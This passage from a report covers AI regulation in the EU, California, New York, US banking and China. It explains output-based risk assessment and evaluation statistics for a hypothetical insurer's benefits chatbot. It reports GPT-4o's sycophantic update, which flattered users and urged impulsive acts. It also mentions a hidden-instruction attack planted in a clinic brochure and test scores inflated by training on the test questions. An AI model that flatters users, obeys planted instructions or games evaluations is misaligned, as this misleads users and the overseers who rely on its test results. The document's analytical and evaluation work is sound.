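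California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies more on publication. Its main duties apply to developers with over $500 million in annual revenue that have used more than 10^26 operations to train a model. Each must publish a framework explaining how it assesses catastrophic risks, when it applies safeguards, how it checks that they are sufficient, and how it responds to critical safety incidents. The developer must follow this framework, review it at least once a year, and publicly explain any material change. A developer that fails to follow its framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million.

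The developer decides most of what it commits to in the framework, so a cautious company may write a vague one that is hard to break. The framework also only has to cover catastrophic risks, which SB 53 defines as those that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve certain kinds of conduct, such as help with biological weapons or a model escaping its developer's control. Wrong denials would not qualify, even at two thousand a month.

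New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and closely follows California's law, with the same revenue threshold and a similar duty to publish a safety framework. It sets a shorter deadline than California does for reporting incidents, and it creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee the developers covered by the act.

### A law on companion chatbots

California's SB 243, also in force since January 2026, covers more ordinary conversations with companion chatbots, which it defines as chatbots that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs by sustaining a relationship over many interactions. If a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must make clear that it is not one. The operator may not offer the chatbot without a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must include referring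 users at risk to crisis services, and the operator must publish its details.

An operator that knows a user is a minor has extra duties. By default, the chatbot must remind the user at least every three hours in a continuing conversation that they should take a break and that it is not human. The operator must also take reasonable measures to prevent sexually explicit images. The reminder is one of the few duties in these laws that address the course of an interaction.

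From July 2027, operators must report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. That figure is a weak measure of safety because it could rise if more users were in distress, the chatbot gained users, or a filter became more sensitive. It also leaves out conversations in which the chatbot should have made a referral but did not. Private lawsuits may give the law more force, since a person harmed by a violation can sue for $1,000 per violation or actual damages, whichever is greater.

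### What American banks must do

US banks have managed risks from models for longer than most companies, though their models were mostly statistical. Guidance from April 2011, known as SR 11-7, set out how banks should validate and monitor their models. On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other banking agencies replaced it with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). In the new guidance, validation includes checking a model's design, comparing its outputs with what later happened, and monitoring whether it still performs as expected. This applies to models a bank buys from a vendor as well as to its own.

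Those methods would suit the benefits assistant well. For example, comparing its answers with later claims decisions could expose some wrong denials. But a footnote excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that act with some independence) because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The main definition would fit a chatbot poorly anyway, since it covers methods that turn data into quantitative estimates. A bank therefore has guidance for the model that scores a loan application but not for the chatbot that explains the score to the applicant.

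The chatbot is still regulated despite the exclusion. The same footnote directs banks to use their own risk management and governance practices to choose suitable controls for anything outside the guidance. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell concludes that generative AI remains subject to the expectations that apply to all banks. The guidance is not binding even for the models it covers, and the agencies will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act against violations of law and "unsafe or unsound practices" that result from poor management of model risk.

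The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, was one of the three agencies. *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC bulletin that accompanied the guidance, announced that the agencies would ask for public input on banks' use of generative and agentic AI. On 4 November the OCC (2026) published *Super Intelligence*, a framework that helps its examiners evaluate such systems. "Super intelligence" here means ordinary AI, and the OCC cited an executive order when it adopted the term.

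The framework has sixteen components, including testing, human oversight, performance monitoring and vendor risk. It recommends stronger controls where a failure would do more harm, even if the technology is simple. A basic program that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that monitoring may cover average performance and rare events that could cause material harm. The benefits assistant's wrong denials would be such events. According to Morrison Foerster, the framework sets no new requirements for banks, but it indicates what examiners may ask about.

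### Which duties bind the benefits assistant?

The table shows how these laws apply to the original assistant, which only answers questions about cover, assuming that the insurer has members in both the EU and the United States.

| Duty | Does it bind the insurer? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk duties, including monitoring | Probably not | Explaining cover is not a listed use |
| AI Act, telling users that they are dealing with AI | Yes, since August 2026 | It applies to systems that interact directly with people, unless this is obvious |
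| AI Act, machine-readable marking of generated text | Probably, since December 2026 at the latest | The insurer is probably the system's provider |
| AI Act, supporting staff knowledge of AI | Yes | It applies to all providers and deployers |
| AI Act, ban on sexual imagery | Yes, with little practical effect | The assistant produces only text |
| AI Act, duties on models with systemic risk | No | They bind the AI company, if its model qualifies |
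| SB 53 and RAISE framework duties | No | They bind large developers of frontier models |
| SB 243, companion chatbots | No | The law exempts bots used only for customer service |
| US bank guidance and examiners' framework | No | They are addressed to banks and their examiners |

None of the duties that clearly bind the insurer requires it to know how often the assistant is wrong. Telling the member that she is talking to AI may make her more careful, and a hidden mark may help software identify the text as AI-generated, but the insurer can do both while the assistant wrongly denies cover for her physiotherapy. The duty on staff knowledge became weaker in July 2026, and providers and deployers must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI but need not guarantee any particular level of it. The duties most relevant to wrong denials still come from the GDPR's accuracy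 principle, where it applies, and from insurance and consumer law.

Some of the negative answers depend on details. Annex III also lists systems that public authorities, or companies acting for them, use to evaluate people's eligibility for essential benefits, including healthcare. If the insurer runs a public scheme and staff or members treat the assistant's replies as decisions, a regulator could argue that the assistant is high-risk. A private insurer appears to have more freedom, because the entry on health insurance covers risk assessment and pricing but not claims. The exemption in SB 243 covers bots used only for customer service, so the insurer could lose it by adding a "wellness companion" that remembers members and chats with them every evening.

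The premium version would clearly be high-risk, but Article 111(2) would exempt it from the high-risk duties if the insurer launched it in the EU in November 2027 and never significantly changed its design. If the same system launched in January 2028, all of those duties would apply. The amendments do not settle whether a new version of the AI company's model, behind the same API, counts as a significant change to the insurer's design.

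## How can a risk assessment cover outputs as well as data?

No law clearly requires the insurer to know how often the benefits assistant is wrong, but the insurer can set a limit for itself. A DPIA starts from the data a system handles. An output-based assessment starts from the harm a reply could do, and has seven steps:

1. Define what the system is for and whom its answers affect.
2. List the harmful outputs and the interactions that could lead to them.
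3. Estimate how often each would occur and how bad it would be.
4. Set a tolerable rate for each.
5. Choose controls and give each one an owner.
6. Record the residual risk and who accepted it.
7. Name the events that will force a new assessment.

### What existing methods supply

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) is a voluntary guide that divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. A profile for generative AI, added in July 2024, lists twelve risks. One is confabulation, NIST's term for false content that a model presents with confidence, such as a wrong denial. The profile recommends setting minimum performance thresholds before release but lets each organisation choose the numbers. *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (Huang, Halak and Kang, 2026) classes the NIST framework's output as guidance and rates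 its results as highly dependent on the assessor.

Version 1.0 is still current, though NIST is revising it. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. Those deletions would probably not change how an insurer assesses wrong denials.

ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI within an organisation, requires impact assessments (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*, 2026). ISO/IEC 42005, published in May 2025, explains how to carry one out. The organisation describes the system, its intended uses and foreseeable misuse, the people affected, and the possible benefits and harms. This is much closer to an output-based assessment than a DPIA is. But ISO/IEC 42005 is only guidance, so an organisation cannot be certified against it, and it sets no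 failure rates.

Safety engineers have analysed hazards in factories, aircraft and medical devices for decades. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), which chemical engineers developed in the 1960s, a team takes each thing a system is meant to do and applies guide words such as "no", "reverse" and "part of" to find ways it could go wrong. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), the team rates each failure for severity, frequency and how hard it is to detect. The detection rating is useful here because wrong denials of cover are much harder to notice than false promises of cover.

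| Step | NIST framework and profile | ISO/IEC 42005 | Hazard analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use and people affected | Yes | Yes, in detail | Yes, mostly for physical harm |
| Harmful outputs | Twelve broad risks | Harms, failures and misuse | A systematic search with guide words |
| Rate and severity | Calls for measurement | Little on rates | Ratings, or measured rates where they exist |
| Tolerable rate | Thresholds without numbers | Thresholds for sensitive uses, without failure rates | Depends on the industry |
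| Controls | About 200 suggested actions | Measures against each harm | Remove the hazard first, then add safeguards, then warnings |
| Residual risk | Document it | Record, report and approve it | Rate the risk again |
| New assessment | Regular review | Review after changes | Review after a design change or accident |

The insurer could use ISO/IEC 42005 to structure the document and HAZOP to find the harmful outputs, but it would still have to supply the numbers.

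### Finding the harmful outputs

The assistant's purpose is to tell members what their plan covers. Its answers affect those members, children and elderly parents whose care someone else arranges, and clinics that lose patients after a wrong denial. Barberá recommends that engineers, privacy and security staff, and representatives of the users look for risks together. For the insurer, call-centre staff may be the most useful participants, because they know which clauses members misread.

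The team could then apply HAZOP's guide words to the intended function, "tell the member correctly whether her plan covers a treatment".

| Guide word | Harmful output | Interaction that could lead to it |
|---|---|---|
| No | The assistant refuses to answer | A filter mistakes a question about a psychiatric drug for a request for medical advice |
| Reverse | It denies cover that the plan provides | The search finds an exclusion but misses the clause that limits it |
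| Part of | It confirms cover but omits the need for approval in advance | The relevant passage is long, and the software cuts off the end |
| Other than | It describes a different plan | The member changed plans in January |
| Late | It leads a member with chest pain to put off care | Several replies about cost add up to advice to wait |

The third column matters because the same harmful output can have different causes, each needing a different control. A better search would help with the missed clause but not with the chest pain conversation. The list will also be incomplete, because members can type anything into a text box, whereas HAZOP was designed for plants with a limited number of pipes and valves. The insurer should therefore add to the list whenever a complaint or test reveals something new.

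### Estimating rate and severity

One common way to estimate probability is to score general features of the system. Barberá demonstrates this with invented scores for a kitchen equipment company's chatbot. She scores each of eight privacy risks from 1 to 4 on seven factors, then averages the scores. The factors include how often people use the system, how robust it is and whether similar systems have failed. All eight risks come out as "low" probability, with averages between 2.0 and 2.3, partly because six of the seven factors have the same score for every risk.

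None of the seven factors measures how many answers are wrong. Suppose the benefits assistant's wrong denials rose from 20 a month to 2,000. The score for the closest factor, robustness, might rise by one point. That would raise the average by only 0.14, which could leave the label unchanged.

Barberá's severity score has a good safeguard against averaging. On seven of its eleven criteria, the highest single score sets a minimum for the overall severity, so several mild scores cannot cancel out one irreversible harm. But one of those seven is the type of data, and the GDPR's special categories, including health data, score the maximum. In her matrix, maximum severity gives a "very high" risk at every level of probability. Every risk involving members' health details would therefore be labelled "very high", and the insurer could not tell from the labels whether a control had helped.

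Galdon Clavell and colleagues, at the auditing firm Eticas, start from a measured rate. They illustrate their method with published results for GPT-4-0314, a model from 2023. Testers placed an email address in the model's context and counted how often the model revealed it. The rate was 0 per cent when the prompt contained no example of such a disclosure, 51 per cent after one example and 84 per cent after three. The average, 45 per cent, would hide this increase, so Galdon Clavell and colleagues grade the system on its worst result and record whether the problem was isolated or widespread.

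They convert each rate into a severity level, so a rate of 51 per cent is level 4 of 5. Those bands are far too coarse for wrong denials, which the insurer might find intolerable even at 0.1 per cent. They add that in regulated settings a single leak of identifying data may justify a higher severity whatever the rate. The insurer would do better to assess rate and severity separately, since how often an error occurs doesn't show how serious it is.

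Suppose that tests and the call centre's experience lead the insurer to expect between 40 and 100 wrong denials a month before it adds any controls. The range is wide, but the insurer can compare it with a limit.

### Setting a tolerable rate

The insurer decides to tolerate at most 20 wrong denials a month in 200,000 conversations, or one in 10,000. This limit is a value judgement, and the insurer should record its reasons. It might compare the limit with how often its call-centre staff wrongly deny cover, or with how many errors it can find and correct each month.

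The assessment should also record which conversations the error rate is based on. Many conversations could not contain a wrong denial, because they are about opening hours or lost cards, or because the plan does not cover the treatment. If the correct answer is "yes, this is covered" in only 40,000 conversations a month, the same 20 errors give a rate of 0.05 per cent among the conversations where a wrong denial was possible. Both rates are correct, but the higher one applies to members asking about covered treatment.

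A single overall limit can also hide errors concentrated in one group. Suppose all 20 wrong denials go to members on an old plan whose scanned documents the search reads badly, and these members have 4,000 conversations a month. The overall error rate is still 0.01 per cent, but theirs is 0.5 per cent. A member on the old plan who asks one question a month has a 5.8 per cent chance of at least one wrong denial in a year. If the errors were spread evenly across all conversations, her chance would be about 0.1 per cent.

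The insurer could apply the 0.01 per cent limit to each plan separately, which would allow the old plan about five wrong denials a year. Galdon Clavell and colleagues likewise calculate a separate leak rate for each type of personal data, because pooling the types hides the worst rate. The insurer could also divide members by language, age or disability. If the old plan's members are mostly elderly, the cluster may raise questions of discrimination as well as accuracy. Limits for smaller groups are fairer, but the insurer needs many more tests to check each one.

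The limit changes more if an error can cause serious injury. Suppose one wrong denial in 100 leads a member to delay urgent treatment and suffer lasting harm. Twenty wrong denials a month would then cause about 24 such injuries in ten years. If the insurer will tolerate no more than one, it must cut the limit to 0.83 wrong denials a month, or one in 240,000 conversations.

The insurer would struggle to show that it had met such a low limit. Safety engineers would first try to remove the hazard. For example, when a message mentions chest pain, insulin or cancer treatment, the software could skip the model, display fixed text about getting care now, and pass the coverage question to a member of staff. The software would still miss some urgent messages, but the insurer can make the trigger broad because an unnecessary transfer does little harm. The 0.01 per cent limit would then apply to the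 remaining conversations, where a mistake is usually easier to correct.

### Recording the decision

The insurer adds a second check on every denial and expects this, together with the fixed text, to cut wrong denials to between 10 and 30 a month. The top of that range is above the limit, so the insurer cannot yet claim that the residual risk is acceptable. It could add more controls or launch to a fifth of its members first. A partial launch would not lower the failure rate, but it would reduce expected wrong denials to between two and six a month while the insurer checks its estimate.

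A shortened entry in the insurer's risk register might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Harmful output | The assistant denies cover that the plan provides |
| Estimate before controls | 40 to 100 a month at full scale |
| Tolerable rate | 0.01 per cent overall and for each plan |
| Controls and owners | Second check on denials (claims department); fixed text for urgent questions (medical director) |
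| Residual estimate | 10 to 30 a month at full scale |
| Decision | Launch to a fifth of members for three months; the head of claims accepts the risk for that period |
| New assessment if | The model, hidden instructions or plan documents change; the assistant gains a new language or task; the measured rate exceeds the limit; one wrong denial leads to a serious injury |

The last row gives the insurer specific triggers for a review, which the GDPR does not supply. Routine edits to plan documents would need only a short check, because staff would soon stop reporting edits if every corrected typo required a full assessment.

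### A standard with pass marks

China's national standard for generative AI services, GB/T 45654, is a rare case of authorities setting numerical pass marks for outputs. The standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation, 2025), took effect on 1 November 2025. The "T" marks it as recommended, but it supports the process companies use to register AI services with the authorities. It mainly targets services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people.

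The provider builds banks of test questions and draws random samples from them.

| Test | Smallest bank | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content, judged by people | 2,000 questions | 1,000 | At least 90 per cent of answers free of all 31 listed risks |
| Harmful content, judged by software | The same bank | 1,000 | At least 90 per cent |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95 per cent refused |
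| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5 per cent refused |

The 31 risks include inciting subversion of the state, nine kinds of discrimination, defamation and breaches of privacy. The 90 per cent mark is in the main text, while the sample sizes and refusal rates are in an appendix of reference methods. The provider must update the banks at least monthly and repeat its safety assessment after important model updates.

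The two refusal tests work well as a pair, because a model that refused everything would pass the first and fail the second. The questions the model should answer include some about China's political system and history, so a provider cannot pass by blocking those subjects. The insurer needs a similar pair of limits, because an assistant that told every member to phone would never wrongly deny cover but would be useless.

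A pass shows that a particular model reached a stated score on a particular set of questions, and an inspector with the same questions can check this. It does not show how often the service fails in use, because the questions target the listed risks. A 10 per cent failure rate on the test therefore does not mean that 10 per cent of ordinary conversations go wrong, which for the benefits assistant would mean up to 20,000 a month. The 90 per cent mark also applies to the model's output before any filter, so the score does not measure what users see.

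A model can also reach the pass mark while failing every question on one subject. Health-based discrimination is one of the 31 risks and needs at least 50 questions in the main bank. In a bank of 2,000, a random sample of 1,000 would contain about 25 of them. A model that failed all of these but passed everything else would still score about 97.5 per cent. The refusal bank needs only 20 questions on the subject out of 500, so the same model could also pass that test by refusing about 96 per cent of the questions it should refuse.

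The provider writes the questions, so it can also make the test easier. The standard suggests using a bank of risky questions to improve the model. If those questions overlap with the test, a high score may only show that the model has learned the answers. CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that translated the standard, doubts that the standard's stricter measures can be enforced while Chinese companies compete so fiercely and release models so quickly.

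For the insurer, the largest gap is accuracy. The standard requires technical measures to reduce errors but sets no general error rate. For medical information and some other sensitive services, the 31 risks include content that grossly contradicts common scientific knowledge. A false statement about one insurer's physiotherapy cover would probably not count, because it contradicts a contract rather than science.

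### Are the likelihoods invented?

A sceptic could object that "10 to 30 wrong denials a month" is only a guess. Nobody can list every question that members might ask, or predict how often each will come up. The questions change with the seasons, and the provider may change the model. A manager who wants to launch can also choose an estimate just below the limit. Barberá, who supports comparing test results with thresholds, accepts that current automated metrics often lack reliability and validity. In earlier interviews, she and Popa-Fabre found that few of the firms formally estimated likelihood.

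Huang and colleagues avoid the problem by assessing deliberate attacks without estimating their likelihood. They score each security control from 0 to 3, using evidence such as configuration files and scan reports. Fixed rules then convert the scores into a feasibility level for each known attack technique, so the same scores always give the same result. Huang and colleagues stress that this level is not a probability. They also proved that strengthening a control can never make an attack look more feasible. When they raised the scores of some controls in five open-source projects, the combined scores for feasibility and impact fell (from 198 to 184 in one project), but the worst-case risk did not fall because other controls were still missing.

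This approach suits the case of the clinic that hides instructions in its brochure, because an attacker who finds a method that works will repeat it, so past frequency is a poor guide to future attacks. The approach suits wrong denials less well, because a system with a filter would get full marks whether members receive two wrong denials a month or 200.

For ordinary errors, the best answer to the sceptic is that a stated range can be tested and corrected. The insurer's estimate implies between 6 and 18 wrong denials in the first three months of the partial launch. If staff compare the assistant's answers with the policy and find 30, the estimate was almost certainly too low. At full scale, that rate would mean 50 wrong denials a month, well above the limit, and the insurer would have to add controls before expanding. If the insurer had only labelled the risk "low", the same result might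 not have shown that the label was wrong. The test works only if the insurer looks for errors itself.

Organisations may face more pressure to state such numbers. NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026) announces draft guidance that encourages organisations to quantify technology risks, including those from AI, in financial, mission and reputational terms that allow comparison with other business risks. The draft is open for comment until 7 December 2026.

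The sceptic has a stronger case on rare, grave injuries. A limit of one such injury in ten years means one in 24 million conversations, which is too rare for any trial period to test directly. The insurer can break the estimate into parts that it can check: how often the assistant wrongly denies cover, how many of those denials concern urgent treatment, and how many members then go without care. Multiplying the three average rates would be misleading, though, if the same people are at higher risk at every stage. For example, a frightened member may describe her symptoms unclearly, which makes a wrong answer more likely, and may also give up on treatment more readily after getting one.

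## What can tests show about behaviour in use?

The insurer expects 10 to 30 wrong denials a month with its controls in place. Before launch, it can check this estimate by asking the assistant questions with known answers. The results will apply to members only if the test has enough questions, the questions resemble members' own, the marking is reliable, and the test runs on the system members will use.

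### Kinds of evaluation

A fixed question set is a list of questions with known answers or marking rules. A tester can rerun it after every change to a system, so it is good for comparing versions. The results show how well the system does on those questions, by the chosen measure. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes a set of 600 election prompts, half harmful requests and half legitimate ones. Two Claude models responded appropriately 100 and 99.8 per cent of the time. "Appropriately" meant declining the harmful requests and helping with the others, so a reply that tried to help but gave the wrong registration deadline could presumably pass.

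In adversarial testing, or red-teaming, testers try to make the assistant fail, for example by hiding instructions in a clinic's brochure. One successful attempt proves the failure is possible. The share of attempts that succeed depends on the testers' skill and persistence, so it is a poor guide to how often ordinary members will see the failure. If the testers find nothing, an attacker with more time may still succeed.

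Testers can look for failures that build up over several turns by simulating conversations in which a second model plays the user, such as the member with chest pain. Anthropic used this method to test whether the same two models would help with covert influence campaigns, and they responded appropriately 90 and 94 per cent of the time. Those scores are lower than the single-prompt scores, but the tasks also differed, so conversation length may not be the reason. The method's weak point is the simulated user, which may write more clearly and stay on the subject longer than a frightened person would.

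Replay runs real users' past questions through a new version of the system, so the wording and the mix of subjects are real. It works best for the first reply, because the member's later messages were responses to the old system's answers. Someone also has to work out the correct answers, and the insurer can replay only the last 90 days of conversations because it deletes older ones.

Real traffic also shows how rare a subject is. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports an analysis of 250,000 conversations from one week. About 0.51 per cent of US conversations in its consumer app were about elections or voting, so a random sample of 1,000 would contain about five. Someone checking how well the app answers voting questions would have to select those conversations deliberately.

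A limited release gives the system to a small share of real users. Unlike the other methods, it shows what happens when people rely on the answers, but only if the organisation measures more than complaints.

### How many clean tests are enough?

Suppose each test has the same probability p of producing a wrong denial, and the tests are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in n tests is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance to 5 per cent and solving for p gives

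p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a model passes all n tests, the 95 per cent upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. If the true rate were any higher, the model would pass all n tests less than one time in twenty. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three.

| Result | Upper bound on the failure rate | Wrong denials a month at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| No failures in 300 tests | 1 per cent | 2,000 |
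| No failures in 3,000 | 0.1 per cent | 200 |
| No failures in 30,000 | 0.01 per cent | 20 |
| One failure in 30,000 | 0.016 per cent | 32 |

An assistant that completes 3,000 tests without a wrong denial could still produce ten times as many wrong denials as the insurer tolerates. Showing that it meets the limit takes about 30,000 tests without a wrong denial.

A system that meets the limit can also fail this test. If the assistant makes ten wrong denials a month, the best case in the insurer's estimate, it has only a 22 per cent chance of answering all 30,000 questions without one. To have a 90 per cent chance of passing, it would need a true rate of about 0.7 wrong denials a month. The insurer should therefore decide in advance what it will do after one or two failures. Otherwise someone will be tempted to correct the assistant's answers to the failed questions, rerun the same set and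 report that it passed.

The insurer can save effort by testing only questions about treatment that the plan covers. The insurer's limit on failures is 0.05 per cent of those conversations, and 6,000 tests without a failure are enough to show that the assistant meets it. A person who spent one minute on each reply could read all 6,000 in 100 hours.

These numbers hold only if the tests are independent. Suppose the insurer writes 300 questions and has a model rephrase each one ten ways. If the assistant misreads the clause on hearing aids, it will probably get most of those ten versions wrong, and if it reads the clause correctly, the other nine add little. Survey statisticians estimate the effective number of tests as

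n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of versions of each question and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 3,000 tests, ten versions and a correlation of 0.5, the effective number is about 545. The upper bound rises from 200 wrong denials a month to about 1,100. Rephrasing is common in practice. To check whether its models searched the web when asked about the midterms, Anthropic used just over 200 distinct prompts in three wordings each.

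The test questions must also resemble what members ask. If staff write tidy questions about current plans, the bound doesn't apply to members who paste in a hospital letter or write in another language. Suppose 5 per cent of conversations are of kinds the test set omits, and the assistant wrongly denies cover in 2 per cent of them. Those conversations alone would produce 200 wrong denials a month, and no number of tests on the other 95 per cent would reveal them. Language can make a large difference. Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, reports on a test of seven AI services before the US midterms. When questions about voting were asked in Spanish, 32 per cent of the responses were a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14 per cent for the same questions in English.

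### Forecasting failures too rare to see

Testers can learn more from a small set of questions by asking each one many times. Suppose the assistant wrongly denies cover for a particular treatment 3% of the time. Asking once would probably miss this, but asking 100 times would probably expose it. Repetition doesn't increase the number of independent questions, but it shows which ones the system sometimes gets wrong.

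Jones, Tong and colleagues used this idea in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025). For each query in a test set, they estimated the probability that it would produce a bad output, such as help with making a dangerous chemical. Most of these probabilities were tiny, but the largest grew predictably as the number of queries increased. The researchers could therefore fit a curve to the largest probabilities in a small sample and extend it. This let them predict how bad behaviour would emerge at up to a thousand times as many queries as they had tested.

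The insurer could use such a forecast to decide where to look, but treating it as proof that the assistant meets the limit would be risky. The method assumes that future questions will come from the same mix as the tested ones, which may stop being true when enrolment season starts or a new exclusion enters the policy. The experiments covered dangerous instructions and attempts to gain power, and misread insurance clauses may follow a different pattern.

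### When a model does the grading

Grading thousands of replies by hand is slow, so testers often use an automated grader, a model that checks whether another model's output meets a criterion. The grader makes mistakes, but the insurer can correct for them if it knows how often they happen.

Suppose the grader flags 2 per cent of outputs as failures. Earlier checks by people have shown that it catches 90 per cent of real failures and wrongly flags 1 per cent of good outputs. If the true failure rate is p, the share that it flags is 0.90p + 0.01(1 − p). Setting this equal to 0.02 and solving for p gives

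p = (0.02 − 0.01) / (0.90 − 0.01) ≈ 1.1 per cent

The epidemiologists Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. The corrected rate is sensitive to the false-alarm rate. If the grader wrongly flagged 1.5 per cent of good outputs, the same 2 per cent would imply a true rate of about 0.6 per cent.

For failures as rare as wrong denials, the correction stops being useful. At the insurer's limit of 20 in 200,000 conversations, this grader would flag about 2,018 conversations, of which 18 would be real failures and 2,000 false alarms. If the insurer believed the false-alarm rate was 1.01 per cent when it was really 1 per cent, the formula would give a failure rate below zero. Nobody can measure the false-alarm rate that precisely with a few hundred examples. The insurer would do better to have staff read every conversation the grader flags, which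 at one minute each would take about 34 hours a month. Staff would still miss the two failures that the grader did not flag.

The 90 per cent figure is uncertain too. If staff plant 100 known wrong denials and the grader catches 90, the true catch rate could plausibly be between 82 and 95 per cent. Planted errors may also be easier to spot than real ones.

High agreement between graders and people may still be too low for this purpose. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) used a small model to extract or grade answers, then checked 1,280 items by hand. People agreed with the automated result 98.7 per cent of the time. That is ample for comparing benchmark scores a few points apart, but the 1.3 per cent disagreement rate is 130 times the insurer's limit. For most benchmarks, the researchers reviewed only answers that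 the software had marked wrong or could not read. This check finds false alarms but not failures that the grader passed, and the correction for grader error needs both rates.

A grader also needs a correct answer to compare against. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) found that a weak grader with good reference answers agreed with human experts more often than a stronger grader with reference answers written by a model. This suggests that the insurer should pay claims staff to write the correct answers before it pays for a better grader.

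Even perfect grading depends on what counts as a failure. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) recalls the dispute over COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending for US courts. The news organisation ProPublica argued that the program was unfair because it wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk more often than white defendants. The developer, analysing the same data, replied that the scores were equally well calibrated across groups. The insurer could have a similar argument over whether a reply that omits a condition is a failure, so it should define failure before anyone counts failures.

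### What OpenAI's release tests missed

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks the update had gone through.

OpenAI's fixed question sets covered subjects such as maths, coding and personality, and the results generally looked good. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model. None of the release tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had discussed the risk and had researchers working on related problems. Some expert testers who talked with the model before launch felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had to choose between the testers' unease and the positive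 results, and it launched the model.

The trial was especially poor at catching this fault. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training signals, and it also used ratings as one of its measures for judging such trials. A model that had learned to please people would therefore do well in both training and the trial. The benefits assistant could have the same problem, since a member may give a thumbs-up to a denial that is kind and clear but wrong.

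OpenAI found the problem within two days of finishing the release by monitoring early use and feedback. It changed the model's hidden instructions that Sunday night and began restoring the old version the next day. It also promised to treat behaviour such as hallucination and deception as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the only evidence is a proxy measure or a tester's judgement. This is OpenAI's own account, written a week after the release, and the company calls its explanation of the training an early assessment. Its admission that it overruled its testers is more credible because it goes against the company's interest.

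Sycophancy came to light quickly because users could see it in the replies, whereas two days of feedback would reveal few wrong denials.

### Testing the product that people use

Many evaluations send questions to a model through its API, because software can ask thousands of questions that way. Consumer chatbots add hidden instructions, search tools, memory and filters to the model. *Challenges of Auditing* (2026) reports that most evaluations of health answers use the API, although many people get health advice from chatbots, and that researchers have barely tested whether the two give meaningfully different answers to the same questions. The practical reason, according to *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), is that studying a model through its chat interface is difficult and costly.

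Wang and colleagues compared the API and chat interface versions of seven systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in spring 2026. They sent identical prompts from nine benchmarks through both within seconds of each other, five times each, using fresh chats with memory off. Accuracy was 3.4 percentage points higher on average through the API. Repeated runs agreed 96.9 per cent of the time through the API and 94.8 per cent through the interface. Some gaps were far larger. On a test of whether a model sides with the user in moral disputes, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 28.4 points better through the API.

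The ranking of the systems also changed. GPT-5.4 Thinking beat GPT-5.3 Instant on a social-bias test through the API but lost to it through the chat interface. A buyer who relied on the API scores could have picked the chat product that did worse on social bias. Wang and colleagues tried to imitate the interface by adding publicly circulated copies of its hidden instructions to their API requests. This made the answers about as inconsistent as the interface's but left the accuracy gap almost unchanged. They could not confirm that the API and the interface used exactly the same model, so part of the gap may come from a difference between models.

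The election test that Gardner describes led to a public dispute over this point. Dewey Digital ran it for Innovating for the Public Good, the nonprofit that Gardner founded, using questions taken word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions. In an October 2026 sample, 13.9 per cent of answers about how to vote were outdated or wrong on a stated fact, and 5.9 per cent could mislead a voter, for example by making her miss a deadline. Claude's answers to voting questions were outdated or wrong about one time in three, Copilot's one in four and ChatGPT's one in ten.

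Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used the company's developer interface, NPR reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (November 2026). The nonprofit answered that it had got comparable results on the web interface.

Anthropic's objection is reasonable in principle. In its consumer app, a question about registration or polling places brings up a banner that links to a nonpartisan voting guide, and Claude can search the web when that feature is on. A bare API request has no banner, and it includes web search only if the developer adds it. But these differences explain the result only if answers in the app were much better, and the nonprofit says they were not. Wang and colleagues found that the API usually did better than the interface, the opposite of what Anthropic's reply implies. Their study doesn't settle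 the matter, though, because they switched off web search where they could, and that is the feature that should help most when a deadline has changed.

To resolve the dispute, someone would have to ask the same questions through both routes on the same day, record whether Claude searched, and decide whether a correct banner makes up for a wrong sentence. Neither side's statement addresses another limitation of the test. People type short phrases into Google but may give a chatbot more detail, such as their state, so the error rate in real conversations could be higher or lower.

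Anthropic's earlier score of 100 per cent on election prompts is consistent with all of this, because that test measured whether Claude followed the company's policy. An auditor who saw only that score might conclude that Claude's voting information was reliable. The insurer should test the benefits assistant through the app that members use, with the real instructions, documents and filter, and record that configuration with the results.

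### Models that recognise a test

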